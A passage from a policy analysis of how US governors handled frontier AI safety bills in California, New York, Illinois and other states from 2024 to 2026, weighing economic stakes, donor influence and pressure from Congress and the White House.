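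A developer can't escape either law by moving its headquarters. New York's covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", and California's doesn't limit its coverage by where a developer is active, according to DLA Piper (2025). A court might require some connection with California, but a company that sells to Californians has one. If OpenAI moved from San Francisco to Austin and kept its customers in both states, it would still have to publish its safety framework and report incidents to both.

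A developer could escape these laws only by withdrawing its models from the states that pass them, which was the second of Lofgren's fears. It would have to give up customers in California, the world's fourth-largest economy, to avoid writing some documents and reports. Withdrawing could make more sense if a law banned the release of the developer's best model, since the company would lose those customers anyway.

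The laws' reach also weakens the economic case for Hochul's redline. A stricter New York law would have applied to a Californian company serving New Yorkers as much as to one based in Manhattan. Developers would have had to meet stricter requirements to serve New Yorkers, but they would have had little reason to employ their engineers elsewhere.

Companies sometimes leave for other reasons, such as taxes or anger at a state's politicians. Musk had threatened to move his companies out of California over its policies, the Los Angeles Times reported, yet he supported SB 1047. A governor can't easily tell which threats are serious, and Newsom may not have wanted to test them. But the case for a veto depended on the bill itself driving companies away, and the bill's opponents never explained how companies would benefit from moving.

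### The timing

Newsom became less resistant to AI rules as the state's economic stake grew, the opposite of what we would expect if a large stake made a governor resist them. Estimates of the tax on stock pay rose from about $10 billion a year in December 2025 to about $14 billion in December 2026, and in September 2026 he revived two of the main ideas in the bill he had vetoed.

A defender of the economic explanation could answer that a governor cares about what a bill puts at risk, not about the whole industry. The expected loss is the tax revenue multiplied by the share of it that the governor expects the bill to drive away. If the revenue is $10 billion and that share is 2 per cent, the expected loss is $200 million. If the revenue rises to $14 billion, the expected loss is smaller than before only if the share falls below about 1.4 per cent.

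SB 53 fits this version well, because its duties were so much lighter than SB 1047's that it was probably less likely to drive companies away. The 2026 proposals are harder to fit because they are stricter than SB 1047 in some respects, so Newsom would have to believe that strict rules had become much less likely to drive companies away. He had some reason to believe this. Several industry leaders were asking for a slowdown, and the largest developers had come to accept outside checks. SB 53 had also been in force since January, and the tax figures show no sign of an exodus, although StateScoop reported that critics had warned the law would push AI development out of California. These figures are weak evidence about stricter laws, however, because SB 53 requires little of companies and rising share prices could hide the effect of a few departures.

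Newsom also had less at stake personally, though California was still as exposed, because Becerra will present the next budget and take the blame if revenue falls. This may have made it easier for Newsom to propose strict rules in his last months. Becerra has endorsed much the same programme, but he has yet to balance a budget. If the stock market falls in 2027, he will have to decide on the new AI bills while looking for services to cut. Gabe Petek, who heads the Legislative Analyst's Office, told Yu that even the $15 billion deficit forecast for 2028-29 without a crash would require the state to reverse essentially every expansion of services since 2019-20 or impose a very large new tax.

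A larger stake can also be a reason to regulate. A state that depends on AI shares would suffer badly if a disaster caused by an AI model frightened investors and customers. Newsom said that SB 53 "builds public trust" in the technology, which is partly an economic argument for safety rules. By late 2026, after AI agents had attacked real companies, a governor could reasonably fear a catastrophe more than a safety audit. There is no sign that Newsom's staff thought about the budget this way, but because a large stake can favor either choice, we can't predict his decision from the industry's size alone.

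### A limit or a justification?

The economic stake may still have limited how strict a bill Newsom would sign in 2024 and 2025. A limit somewhere between SB 53 and SB 1047 would explain why he signed the first and vetoed the second. The limit would have had to rise for him to sign what his administration recommended in 2026, and a growing stake can't explain that rise. But he hasn't had to sign any of those recommendations, so the limit may be lower than they suggest.

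Newsom seems to have used the figures more to justify his decisions than to reach them. He could cite California's 32 leading companies as something to protect when he vetoed a bill, and as proof that regulation and growth go together when he signed one. His concern may still have been sincere. He had admired the technology industry for decades, and the state's dependence on it probably made him readier to believe warnings about SB 1047. But believing those warnings would have led him to a veto even if he hadn't considered tax revenue.

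Comparing New York with California gives a rough check. If the size of a state's AI industry determined how strict a law its governor would accept, Hochul should have accepted a clearly stricter law than Newsom did, because she had less to lose. Instead she insisted on one only slightly stricter than his, so the two states' laws differ far less than their economic stakes. The comparison is weaker because Hochul had California's law to copy.

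## Did national politicians press the governors?

In August 2024, eight Democrats in Congress publicly asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, and he vetoed it six weeks later. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed one in New York. In 2026, White House officials pressured Republican legislators in several states, and the frontier bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska either stalled or lost their rules for developers.

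### The Democrats who opposed SB 1047

The members of Congress wrote to Newsom while the Assembly was still working on the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which handles AI, led the group. Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa also signed. Pelosi, who had stepped down as the Democrats' leader in the House but remained very influential, spoke separately.

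| Date (2024) | Who | Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna and five others | Newsom | Veto the bill if it passes |
| 16 August | Pelosi | The public | None to Newsom; she called the bill ill-informed |
| 19 August | Lofgren and Eshoo | Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, with a copy to Newsom | Reject the bill even as amended |
| 29 August | Pelosi | Radio listeners | None to Newsom; she said California should not pass it |

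In the letter of 15 August, the eight members argued that methods for finding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). They thought Wiener had focused on extreme and hypothetical dangers and neglected existing ones, such as deepfakes and disinformation. They also said that developers could not reasonably control what others did with their open-source models.

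Pelosi cited the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li as an authority. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reported that she called the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed" on the station's radio programme *Forum*.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made the most detailed case against the bill in the second letter, which they wrote after Wiener had softened it. They called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said there was too little evidence for such a restrictive law. To stop people from building biological or chemical weapons with AI, they preferred federal controls on the physical materials and equipment. They also pointed out that if California restricted open models, Californians could still download one released in another state. That is a fair point about any state's AI law, but it supports a federal law better than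 it supports having no law, and Congress had no frontier bill close to passing.

Transformer wrote that the members were wrong to say the bill forced developers to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. According to Transformer, the guidance did exist and the bill did not require anyone to follow it. Under the final text, developers only had to consider it.

Lofgren and Eshoo, two of SB 1047's critics in Congress, also said they would support its public computing cluster and whistleblower protections, and they called its new public reporting duties a positive change. A year later, Wiener built SB 53 mostly from those three provisions, though nobody has shown that he chose them because of what Lofgren and Eshoo said.

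### Why this was unusual

Members of Congress cannot vote on California bills and normally stay out of state legislation. The signatories acknowledged that it was "somewhat unusual for us, as sitting Members of Congress" to comment, as quoted in GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. They were also asking a Democratic governor to veto a bill that the Democratic legislature had not finished voting on.

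California's Democrats in Congress usually defend the state's laws against federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Lofgren and Eshoo said they had fought to protect its privacy laws and its special powers over air pollution, but that on frontier AI the state should defer to Congress.

Critics suspected other motives. Transformer pointed out that Google, which lobbied against the bill, was a major donor to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. Politico reported a theory that Pelosi wanted to deny Wiener a victory because he might run against her daughter for her seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that the people saying this "don't know what they're talking about". The blog Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, added that her investments leaned towards AI, though it called her ties to tech investors and donors in San Francisco the "boring explanation". We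 can't infer much about Newsom from these suspicions, because he would have seen the same letter whether or not it was sincere.

No public account describes what the members told Newsom privately, but it would be surprising if neither Lofgren nor Pelosi ever raised the bill with him. Lofgren sat next to him at the Democratic convention a few days after she wrote to him, and Roll Call published a photograph of them there. Pelosi has mentored him for decades, according to Axios' *Pelosi's new campaign* (2026). When Newsom said that the outcome might depend on the last person to call, he didn't say who was calling.

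### Threat, information or cover?

Powerful allies can affect a governor's decision in at least three ways. They can threaten to withhold help, tell him what colleagues and donors want, or give him cover by sharing the blame for a decision he already favours. In the earlier model, threats and cover reduce c, the harm a veto does him, while information may change his estimate of c or lower g, his preferred strictness.

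There is little evidence that Pelosi threatened Newsom. She could have withheld the help of her donor network, which Axios describes as one of the strongest in Democratic politics, but nobody has reported that she used it as leverage over SB 1047. By February 2026 she was promoting Newsom as a presidential candidate. That could be a reward for the veto, but she had mentored him for decades and would probably have promoted him anyway.

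The letter more plausibly influenced Newsom by giving him information. Investors were lobbying him themselves, so he didn't need Lofgren to tell him what they thought. But the letter informed him that Democrats who worked on AI policy, with scientists on their staff, thought the bill rested on weak evidence. He later made some of the same arguments. In August they contrasted "hypothetical existential risks" with "demonstrable AI risks", and in September he drew the same contrast on stage at Dreamforce. His complaint about evidence in the veto message resembles theirs.

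Newsom's odd objection that the bill covered only the largest models had a faint precedent. Lofgren and Eshoo worried that if only a few big companies had to comply, those companies would gain influence over the regulator. They wanted ways for small firms to meet the same requirements. But they were concerned about competition, while Newsom worried that small models might be dangerous.

The overlap doesn't prove that Newsom got his arguments from the national politicians, because industry opponents were making much the same arguments that summer. He also rejected one of the politicians' main points, that California should defer to Congress. He wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress".

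Political cover explains the letter's role at least as well as pressure does. A veto alone would have looked like siding with Google, Meta and OpenAI against legislators from Newsom's own party. The letter let him side with Pelosi and eight Democratic members of the House as well. Lofgren praised him for the veto the same day in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Newsom did not mention her or Pelosi in his veto message, but he hardly needed to, since journalists did. It is less clear that he had already decided when the letter arrived, because he still described himself as undecided a month later.

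The record better supports the idea that members of Congress gave Newsom information or political cover than the idea that they threatened him, but it doesn't show whether it was information or cover. It also suggests that their opposition was not enough by itself to stop the bill. Rivas received the same arguments as Newsom, and the Assembly he led passed the bill anyway. Newsom was easier to persuade because he already worried about over-regulation.

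### Congress and Trump's order

By 2025, Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, and the federal government had moved from asking states to wait to trying to block their AI laws. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In early December, Republican leaders tried to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill and failed again. The article *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* names two Republican governors, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Ron DeSantis of Florida, among the opponents.

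Trump then acted alone. The order he signed on 11 December, reprinted in Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of "50 different regulatory regimes" and calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, as the law firm Mintz points out in Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Trump instead gave federal officials several ways to make such laws costly:

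- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies were to consider giving certain grants only to states that passed no conflicting AI law or promised not to enforce one.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones.

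The grant conditions matter most to a governor deciding whether to sign or veto a bill, because her state could lose grant money if she signs it.

### Did Washington influence Hochul?

Hochul sent legislators her redline on 9 December, two days before Trump signed the order. The order can't have caused the redline, but the threat of it might have. Trump had said on 8 December that he would sign one that week, and Congress had been debating a ban for months.

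This pressure may have pushed Hochul towards California's text. If Trump's complaint was that every state had different rules, two large states with the same rules would be harder to attack. Her praise for a "unified benchmark" is consistent with this. Tech:NYC welcomed the match with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" in the absence of federal action.

But copying SB 53 gave New York little legal protection. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and Trump had told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The proposed federal standard would also specifically override state disclosure rules. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) predicted in March that the administration would go after California's and New York's frontier laws first. SB 53 was therefore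 an odd choice if Hochul's lawyers wanted to keep New York out of court. She may still have wanted California as an ally, or wanted to answer the argument about a patchwork of state laws.

The opposite theory is that Trump made signing more attractive. A Democratic governor who vetoed an AI safety bill a week after his order would have seemed to be obeying him. The bill's sponsors made sure she knew this. On the day of the order, Gounardes called it a "reckless, irresponsible move" and presented the RAISE Act as the answer to Republican inaction (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes*, 2025). After the signing, Axios reported, Bores said that they had defeated an attempt by Trump and his donors to stop the bill. CIO Dive called the act "a shot across the bow" and reported that it was the first state AI law enacted after the order.

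Hochul was milder. She said in her press release that New York was acting "as the federal government lags behind, failing to implement common-sense regulations". She was complaining that Washington had done too little, which she could have said about Congress at any time in the previous three years. If she had mainly wanted to defy Trump, the stricter bill that legislators had passed would have served that purpose better.

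The two theories are compatible because they explain different decisions. The wish for a common standard would explain the text she proposed on 9 December. Opposition to Trump would explain why she signed on 19 December and perhaps why she made concessions in between. In the earlier model, Trump's order made a veto less attractive, so she would accept a slightly stricter bill than before. But insiders had expected her to sign since October, and negotiators often make concessions in the last week without a president's intervention. The order probably reduced an already small chance of a veto.

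Newsom had been citing federal inaction since his 2024 veto message, when Joe Biden was president. By September 2026 he was blaming Trump by name, and the quarrel with Trump had made the argument much more useful to a Democrat.

### The White House and Republican states

The White House put its most direct pressure on Republicans.

| State | Bill | Reported White House action | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
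| Utah | HB 286: safety plans and incident reports from large AI developers | Talks with the sponsor, then a memo on 12 February 2026 | Stalled in the House |
| Tennessee | SB 2171: rules for frontier developers and chatbots | Suggested cuts, according to the sponsor | Amendment removed the frontier rules |
| Nebraska | LB 1083: risk management and transparency | Asked for changes, according to unnamed sources | Narrowed to chatbots |
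| Florida | DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which is not a frontier safety bill | Contacted the House speaker | Speaker refused to hold a vote |

Utah is the best-known case. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote HB 286, a bill much like SB 53 with extra protections for children, and a House committee backed it unanimously. White House officials then spent about two weeks urging him to drop it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The one-sentence memo that followed, the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda" but gives no legal objection or suggested changes.

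Advocates for the bill blame the memo for killing it, but the private conversations fit the dates somewhat better. They began around the start of February, and KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that the bill had already been stuck since then. State leaders may also have had doubts. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said he could understand the administration's concerns about national security, according to Cabrera's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026).

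Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, publicly objected to the interference and said that regulation "should be left to the states". But he was most worried about chatbots that harm children. "It's one thing if we're fighting China, and you're developing your model," he said, but he promised to get involved once companies sold sexualised chatbots to Utah's children. HB 286 did not reach him, and his focus on children leaves some doubt about how hard he would have fought for the parts of the bill that resembled SB 53.

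The evidence from Tennessee is stronger, because the bill's sponsor confirmed the White House's involvement in a public hearing. On 7 April, Senator Ken Yager told a committee, "This bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House." He said that a phone call that morning had led to the amendment, and that the bill no longer regulated a company "simply because they are a frontier developer", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The amendment kept only the chatbot rules, which fits Trump's order exempting child safety laws from the preemption he wanted Congress to pass.

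Florida Governor Ron DeSantis disagreed with the White House over state AI laws. He had made his AI bill a priority, and the state Senate passed it. The House speaker, Daniel Perez, would not take it up, and his office told The Daily Signal that states should not interfere with Trump's ability to lead on AI. Perez seems to have disliked the bill already, so he may have needed little persuading from the White House. In June, DeSantis called the White House's preemption plans "bad policy and even worse politics", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*.

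Some of this pressure was financial. Supporters of an AI liability bill in Missouri faced warnings that the state could lose $900 million in broadband funding, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. That bill wasn't about frontier models either, but governors could infer that a frontier bill might also put federal funding at risk.

The Wall Street Journal found that the White House had lobbied legislators and governors in at least six Republican states, as PYMNTS reported. These accounts include no governor who changed position. The documented pressure affected legislators, before any bill reached a governor. Some of the bills might have failed without it. Democrats in Virginia tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills the same year, according to Pluribus News.

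Many Republican legislators resented the pressure. On 3 March, more than 50 of them from 22 states wrote to Trump that efforts to discourage state AI laws "risk infringing on states’ rights", Mintz reports.

### How the parties changed places

In 2024, prominent Democrats told California to leave frontier AI to Washington, and in 2026 a Republican White House told Republican states the same thing. Lofgren and her colleagues published pages of argument but had no formal power over California. The White House could threaten states with lawsuits and the loss of grants, and it sent Utah only one sentence, without giving reasons.

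Democrats had meanwhile begun defending state laws. The simplest explanation is that a different party held the White House. Deferring to the federal government meant trusting Biden's officials, and perhaps Harris's, in August 2024, but Trump's after January 2025. A Democrat could therefore have come to support state laws without changing her mind about how dangerous AI was, though by 2026 there was also more evidence of danger.

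On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, which neither California nor New York requires. House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. The party had moved since 2024, when Lofgren welcomed Newsom's veto by saying that frontier AI "should be handled at the federal level".

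## How have other governors treated comparable bills?

JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, ten days after it reached him, without sending it back for changes. The law copies most of California's SB 53 but adds the yearly outside audits that California's legislators had dropped from their bill. Ned Lamont of Connecticut had signed a much narrower law on frontier models about a month earlier. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 still seems to be the only veto of a frontier AI safety bill.

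### What the Illinois law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its size thresholds and its definition of a critical safety incident from SB 53, so most duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It takes its reporting deadlines from New York, along with the rule that large developers must register with the state and pay the state's costs.

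The main addition is that a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has published the documents the law requires and followed its own safety framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may redact the auditor's report before publishing it and sending it to the state.

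This kind of audit can't show that a model is safe. A company that runs every test its framework promises can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, made this point to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. As a next step, he wants outside experts to judge the models themselves. But the audits fill one gap in SB 53, which relies on companies to say truthfully whether they are keeping their promises.

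Reports give different start dates because the law takes effect in two stages. Registration, incident reports and whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The delay matters mostly for the audits, since California already requires the largest developers to publish frameworks.

Only the Illinois attorney general can seek the law's main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law gives injured people no new right to sue, but it doesn't block lawsuits under other laws. It also bars Illinois cities from regulating frontier models themselves.

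### How the bill passed

Legislators used an old placeholder bill, and its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the first amendment on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. All five opponents were Republicans, but the Republican leaders of both chambers signed on as sponsors.

Most of the bargaining had happened before that. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes two long hearings in April and private talks that included OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had hired lobbyists in the state capital. Edly-Allen had first sponsored a stricter bill that would also have required child protection plans for chatbots, and Anthropic supported the House version of it. She switched to SB 315 after the talks identified "recommendations and red lines". Moore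 doesn't say whose red lines they were.

OpenAI had started the year supporting a very different bill, SB 3444, which would have protected a frontier developer from liability for mass deaths or more than $1 billion of damage if it had published a safety protocol and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI's Chris Lehane later said that the company's blanket support for the bill had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. This is hard to believe, because the shield came first in the bill's official summary. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to committee on 22 May, the day after passing SB 315.

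By then OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. OpenAI wanted Congress to set the rules, but its staff told legislators that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could serve as a national standard in the meantime.

The trade groups objected mainly to the audits. TechNet complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That is a reasonable objection to a new kind of audit, but it is weaker when the auditor mostly checks a company against its own written promises. The American Innovators Network, which had campaigned against New York's RAISE Act with support from Andreessen Horowitz, said that start-ups with few or no lawyers could not afford the audits. But only companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an auditor. The network's director, Jeremy Kudon, made a better point in an interview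 for *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026). He said that companies adapting other people's large models might count as frontier developers. They would then have to publish reports and disclose incidents, though not pay for audits.

Kudon also complained that the audits broke with the idea of three states "all following the same framework". His group had earlier fought New York's bill but was now defending the common text against an addition. The Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google and Andreessen Horowitz, still wanted legislators to reject the whole bill. It sent them a letter on the morning of 27 May, and the House passed the bill that day with no votes against.

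### Did Pritzker ask for changes?

The closest thing to a request from Pritzker came from the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which is part of his administration and will run the new system. Schweikert lists it among those who asked for the late Senate amendments, along with Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and Senate Republicans. Those amendments set qualifications for auditors, protected companies' confidential information, delayed the main duties to 2028 and made developers pay fees. The agency had an obvious interest in the fees, but the reports don't link each change to the group that wanted it. The Republicans probably wanted the auditor qualifications. Their Senate leader, John Curran, had complained that the first draft would let his next-door neighbour be an auditor, and he became a sponsor two weeks later.

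Pritzker's administration had some influence on the bill, but used it before the bill passed and left the audits in. On the evening of the House vote, Pritzker posted that he looked forward to signing the bill, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

Pritzker could have changed the bill after it passed. The Illinois constitution gives the governor an amendatory veto, which lets him return a bill with specific changes that become law if a majority of each chamber accepts them. This is a more formal version of what Hochul did with her redline. It would have been risky for Pritzker, because Illinois legislators need only three fifths of each chamber to override a veto, or 71 votes in the House and 36 in the Senate, and SB 315 had passed with 110 and 52. But New York's Senate had also passed the RAISE Act almost unanimously, and Hochul still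 demanded a new text.

At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar laws but that many of them were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". He also said that guardrails could benefit the industry and the public. He spoke more harshly than Newsom or Hochul did when they signed their laws, though two of the industry's leading companies supported the bill and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing.

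### Other frontier bills that reached a governor

Connecticut's SB 5 is a 39-section law that mostly concerns chatbots, hiring software and social media. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026) announced the signing on 2 June. One section takes its frontier thresholds from California and New York. Since 1 October 2026, it has protected frontier developers' workers who report catastrophic risks and required large developers to set up internal channels for such reports, according to Morrison Foerster (2026).

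Lamont, a Democrat, had been reluctant to regulate AI. In 2024 Connecticut's House dropped a broader AI bill because he was expected to veto it. The industry has fought whistleblower protection less than any other part of these laws, so his signature is weak evidence of whether he would accept audits or incident reports.

Newsom signed two laws on voluntary outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, two months after SB 315. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that from 2029, only auditors on California's new register may carry out the audits AB 1405 covers. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

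### Virginia and Colorado: a different kind of bill

Two earlier decisions were on bills about algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophes. Both bills covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and put duties on the businesses that use such systems as well as on their developers. A governor could therefore expect complaints from banks, hospitals and employers across the state, whereas a frontier bill affects a handful of very large companies.

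Glenn Youngkin, Virginia's Republican governor, vetoed HB 2094 on 24 March 2025. He argued that it would drive jobs and investment out of the state, that its rigid rules could not keep up with the technology, and that small firms without large legal departments would suffer most. He also said existing laws already covered discrimination and privacy. Democrats controlled the legislature, so this was an ordinary veto of the other party's bill, whereas Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after his own party had passed it.

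Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, signed SB 205 on 17 May 2024 despite having many of the same doubts. In his signing statement, he worried that the law would hurt the state's technology industry, add to a patchwork of state laws, and hold companies responsible for discriminatory results even when they were unintentional. He asked legislators to improve the law before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

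Polis took two years to get the changes he wanted, while Hochul got hers in ten days, perhaps because he signed the first bill with only a request for changes and she had an agreement on a second bill. Once Polis had given up his veto by signing, legislators who liked the law could wait for it to take effect. In August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026 instead of rewriting it. That December, Trump singled it out for criticism in his order against state AI laws. Colorado scaled the law back in 2026, Mondaq reported.

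### Comparing the governors

The table sets Pritzker beside Newsom and Hochul on the four explanations.

| | Newsom | Hochul | Pritzker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | Expected to run for president in 2028 | Ran for re-election in 2026 | Possible presidential candidate in 2028; ran for re-election in 2026 |
| Need for donors | High | High | Low, because he can pay for his own campaigns |
| State's AI industry | Largest in the country | Much smaller, but third in AI job postings | Smaller still, with no large frontier developer based there |
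| National politicians | Democrats in Congress asked for a veto in 2024; Trump opposed state AI laws in 2025 | Trump signed his order eight days before she signed | Trump's order already in force; no known request for a veto |
| Decision | Vetoed SB 1047, signed the milder SB 53 | Signed after legislators agreed to replace the text | Signed a stricter law than SB 53 as passed |

Ambition looks weaker as an explanation for the governors' differences. Newsom and Pritzker could both expect to compete for the same nomination, yet Newsom vetoed a strict bill and Pritzker signed a law stricter than California's. Ambition could still explain this if public concern about AI had made strictness more politically rewarding by 2026. Rivalry may also have contributed. Pritzker's office called SB 315 the strongest AI accountability framework in the country, according to MeriTalk, and ten weeks later Newsom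 ordered his staff to study compulsory audits. But the hacking incidents happened in between and are a simpler explanation for Newsom's order.

Being able to do without donors evidently doesn't make a governor strict on AI. Pritzker fits the donor explanation, since he is an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune and spent more than $170 million of his own money on his first campaign for governor, so he had little need for donations from Ron Conway's friends. But Youngkin, Polis and Lamont are also rich and put millions into their own campaigns. Youngkin vetoed his bill, Polis signed his reluctantly, and Lamont resisted AI rules for years. Not needing donors may still free a governor to act on his own views, which for Polis, who had made his money from internet companies, included a dislike of regulating them. A governor who did depend on technology donors could also have signed SB 315, since OpenAI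 and Anthropic wanted him to.

The economic explanation fits better. Of these three states, Illinois had the least AI industry to lose and got the strictest law. It mainly offers AI companies customers, and companies can't avoid the law by moving their engineers elsewhere if they want to keep those customers. Dougherty reports that legislators estimated Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Youngkin's veto also fits, because he gave jobs and investment as reasons and Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Connecticut fits badly, since it has little AI industry and got the mildest frontier law. Newsom's call for stricter rules in late 2026 also fits badly, because California had more at stake than ever.

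The comparison also suggests that national politicians have more influence over governors of their own party. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after Democrats in Congress asked him to, while Trump's opposition did not stop Newsom, Hochul or Pritzker from signing AI safety bills. Pritzker defied Trump even though Trump's order threatened states' broadband money. Around the time it published Moore's article, Capitol News Illinois reported that Pritzker wanted Washington to release $1 billion of that money. In Utah, by contrast, the Republican sponsor's bill died when the session closed on 6 March, after the White House opposed it, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

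Illinois Republicans voted for SB 315 anyway, which is some evidence against the idea that Trump controls his party on this subject. But they were a small minority who could not have blocked the bill, so the White House had little reason to pressure them.

These decisions are weak evidence of how governors treat frontier bills, because only four governors have made one and they did not decide independently. Illinois and Connecticut copied definitions that California had already enacted, and the largest developers had to follow California's law whatever Pritzker did. Signing SB 315 therefore imposed few new duties beyond the audits, whereas signing SB 1047 would have made California the first state to regulate these companies.

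Public concern about AI and the evidence of danger also grew between 2024 and 2026. Newsom had complained in 2024 that the risks were hypothetical, while Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, could point to an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. Comparing Pritzker in 2026 with Newsom in 2024 therefore mixes differences between the governors with changes over those two years. Comparing them in the summer of 2026 is fairer. Pritzker still looks stricter, but each governor could sign only what his legislature sent him.

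Pritzker's signature also gives only a lower bound on how strict a bill he would sign. If SB 53 is a 5 and SB 315 is a 6 on the earlier 0-to-10 scale, his limit could be anywhere from 6 to 10. Illinois legislators have not yet sent him a frontier bill that OpenAI and Anthropic both oppose.

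## Did the governor's desk decide more than lobbying in the legislature?

For the frontier AI bills, the answer depends on what it means for a governor to decide a bill's fate. It could mean at least three things: she acts last, she changes the outcome because another governor would have handled the same bill differently, or most of the changes to the text happen while the bill is with her.

| Bill | Did the governor act last? | Would another governor have changed the result? | Where did most of the text change? |
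|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | Probably | In the legislature |
| SB 53 | Yes | Perhaps, if legislators had feared a veto less | In the legislature |
| RAISE Act | Yes | Probably | In talks with Hochul after passage |
| SB 315 | Yes | Probably not | In the legislature |

Governors act last on every bill, including the hundreds that nobody disputes, so we learn very little from the fact that they act last. Counting changes to the text can also mislead. Newsom did not change a word of SB 1047, but his veto mattered more than all of Wiener's amendments combined. A governor can also shape a bill he signs unchanged, if legislators have already cut it to suit him. The second sense is the most useful because it concerns what the governor caused, but it is also the hardest to test.

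### The case for the governor

The industry lost in both legislatures before the governors gave it what it wanted. SB 1047 "easily passed" both chambers, as Roll Call (2024) put it, although Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. A bill needs 41 votes in California's Assembly and 21 in the Senate, and SB 1047 got 48 and 30. To stop it in the legislature, opponents would have had to win over eight more Assembly members or ten more senators. Once it passed, they had to persuade only Newsom. After he vetoed it, the investor Marc Andreessen thanked him on X for "siding with California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute".

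New York offers a cleaner comparison because nearly all the legislators who passed the RAISE Act almost unanimously in June 2025 were still in office in December, when their leaders accepted a replacement text. No one has reported that they had changed their minds about the bill. The main difference was that they now had to bargain with Hochul, but California had also enacted SB 53 in the meantime and the industry had spent six months campaigning.

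Business groups have had reason to concentrate on New York's governor since 2019. Republicans had controlled the state Senate for most of the previous 50 years and stopped many bills that business disliked. Bragg and Mellins found that when Democrats took the chamber, those groups "looked to the executive." Governor Andrew Cuomo began using chapter amendments more heavily that year. Judith Enck, who advised two earlier governors on the environment, told Bragg and Mellins that Hochul's administration uses the process to gut bills and "never to strengthen" them. The RAISE Act mostly fits her description, though a few of the provisions it took from California were stricter than New York's own.

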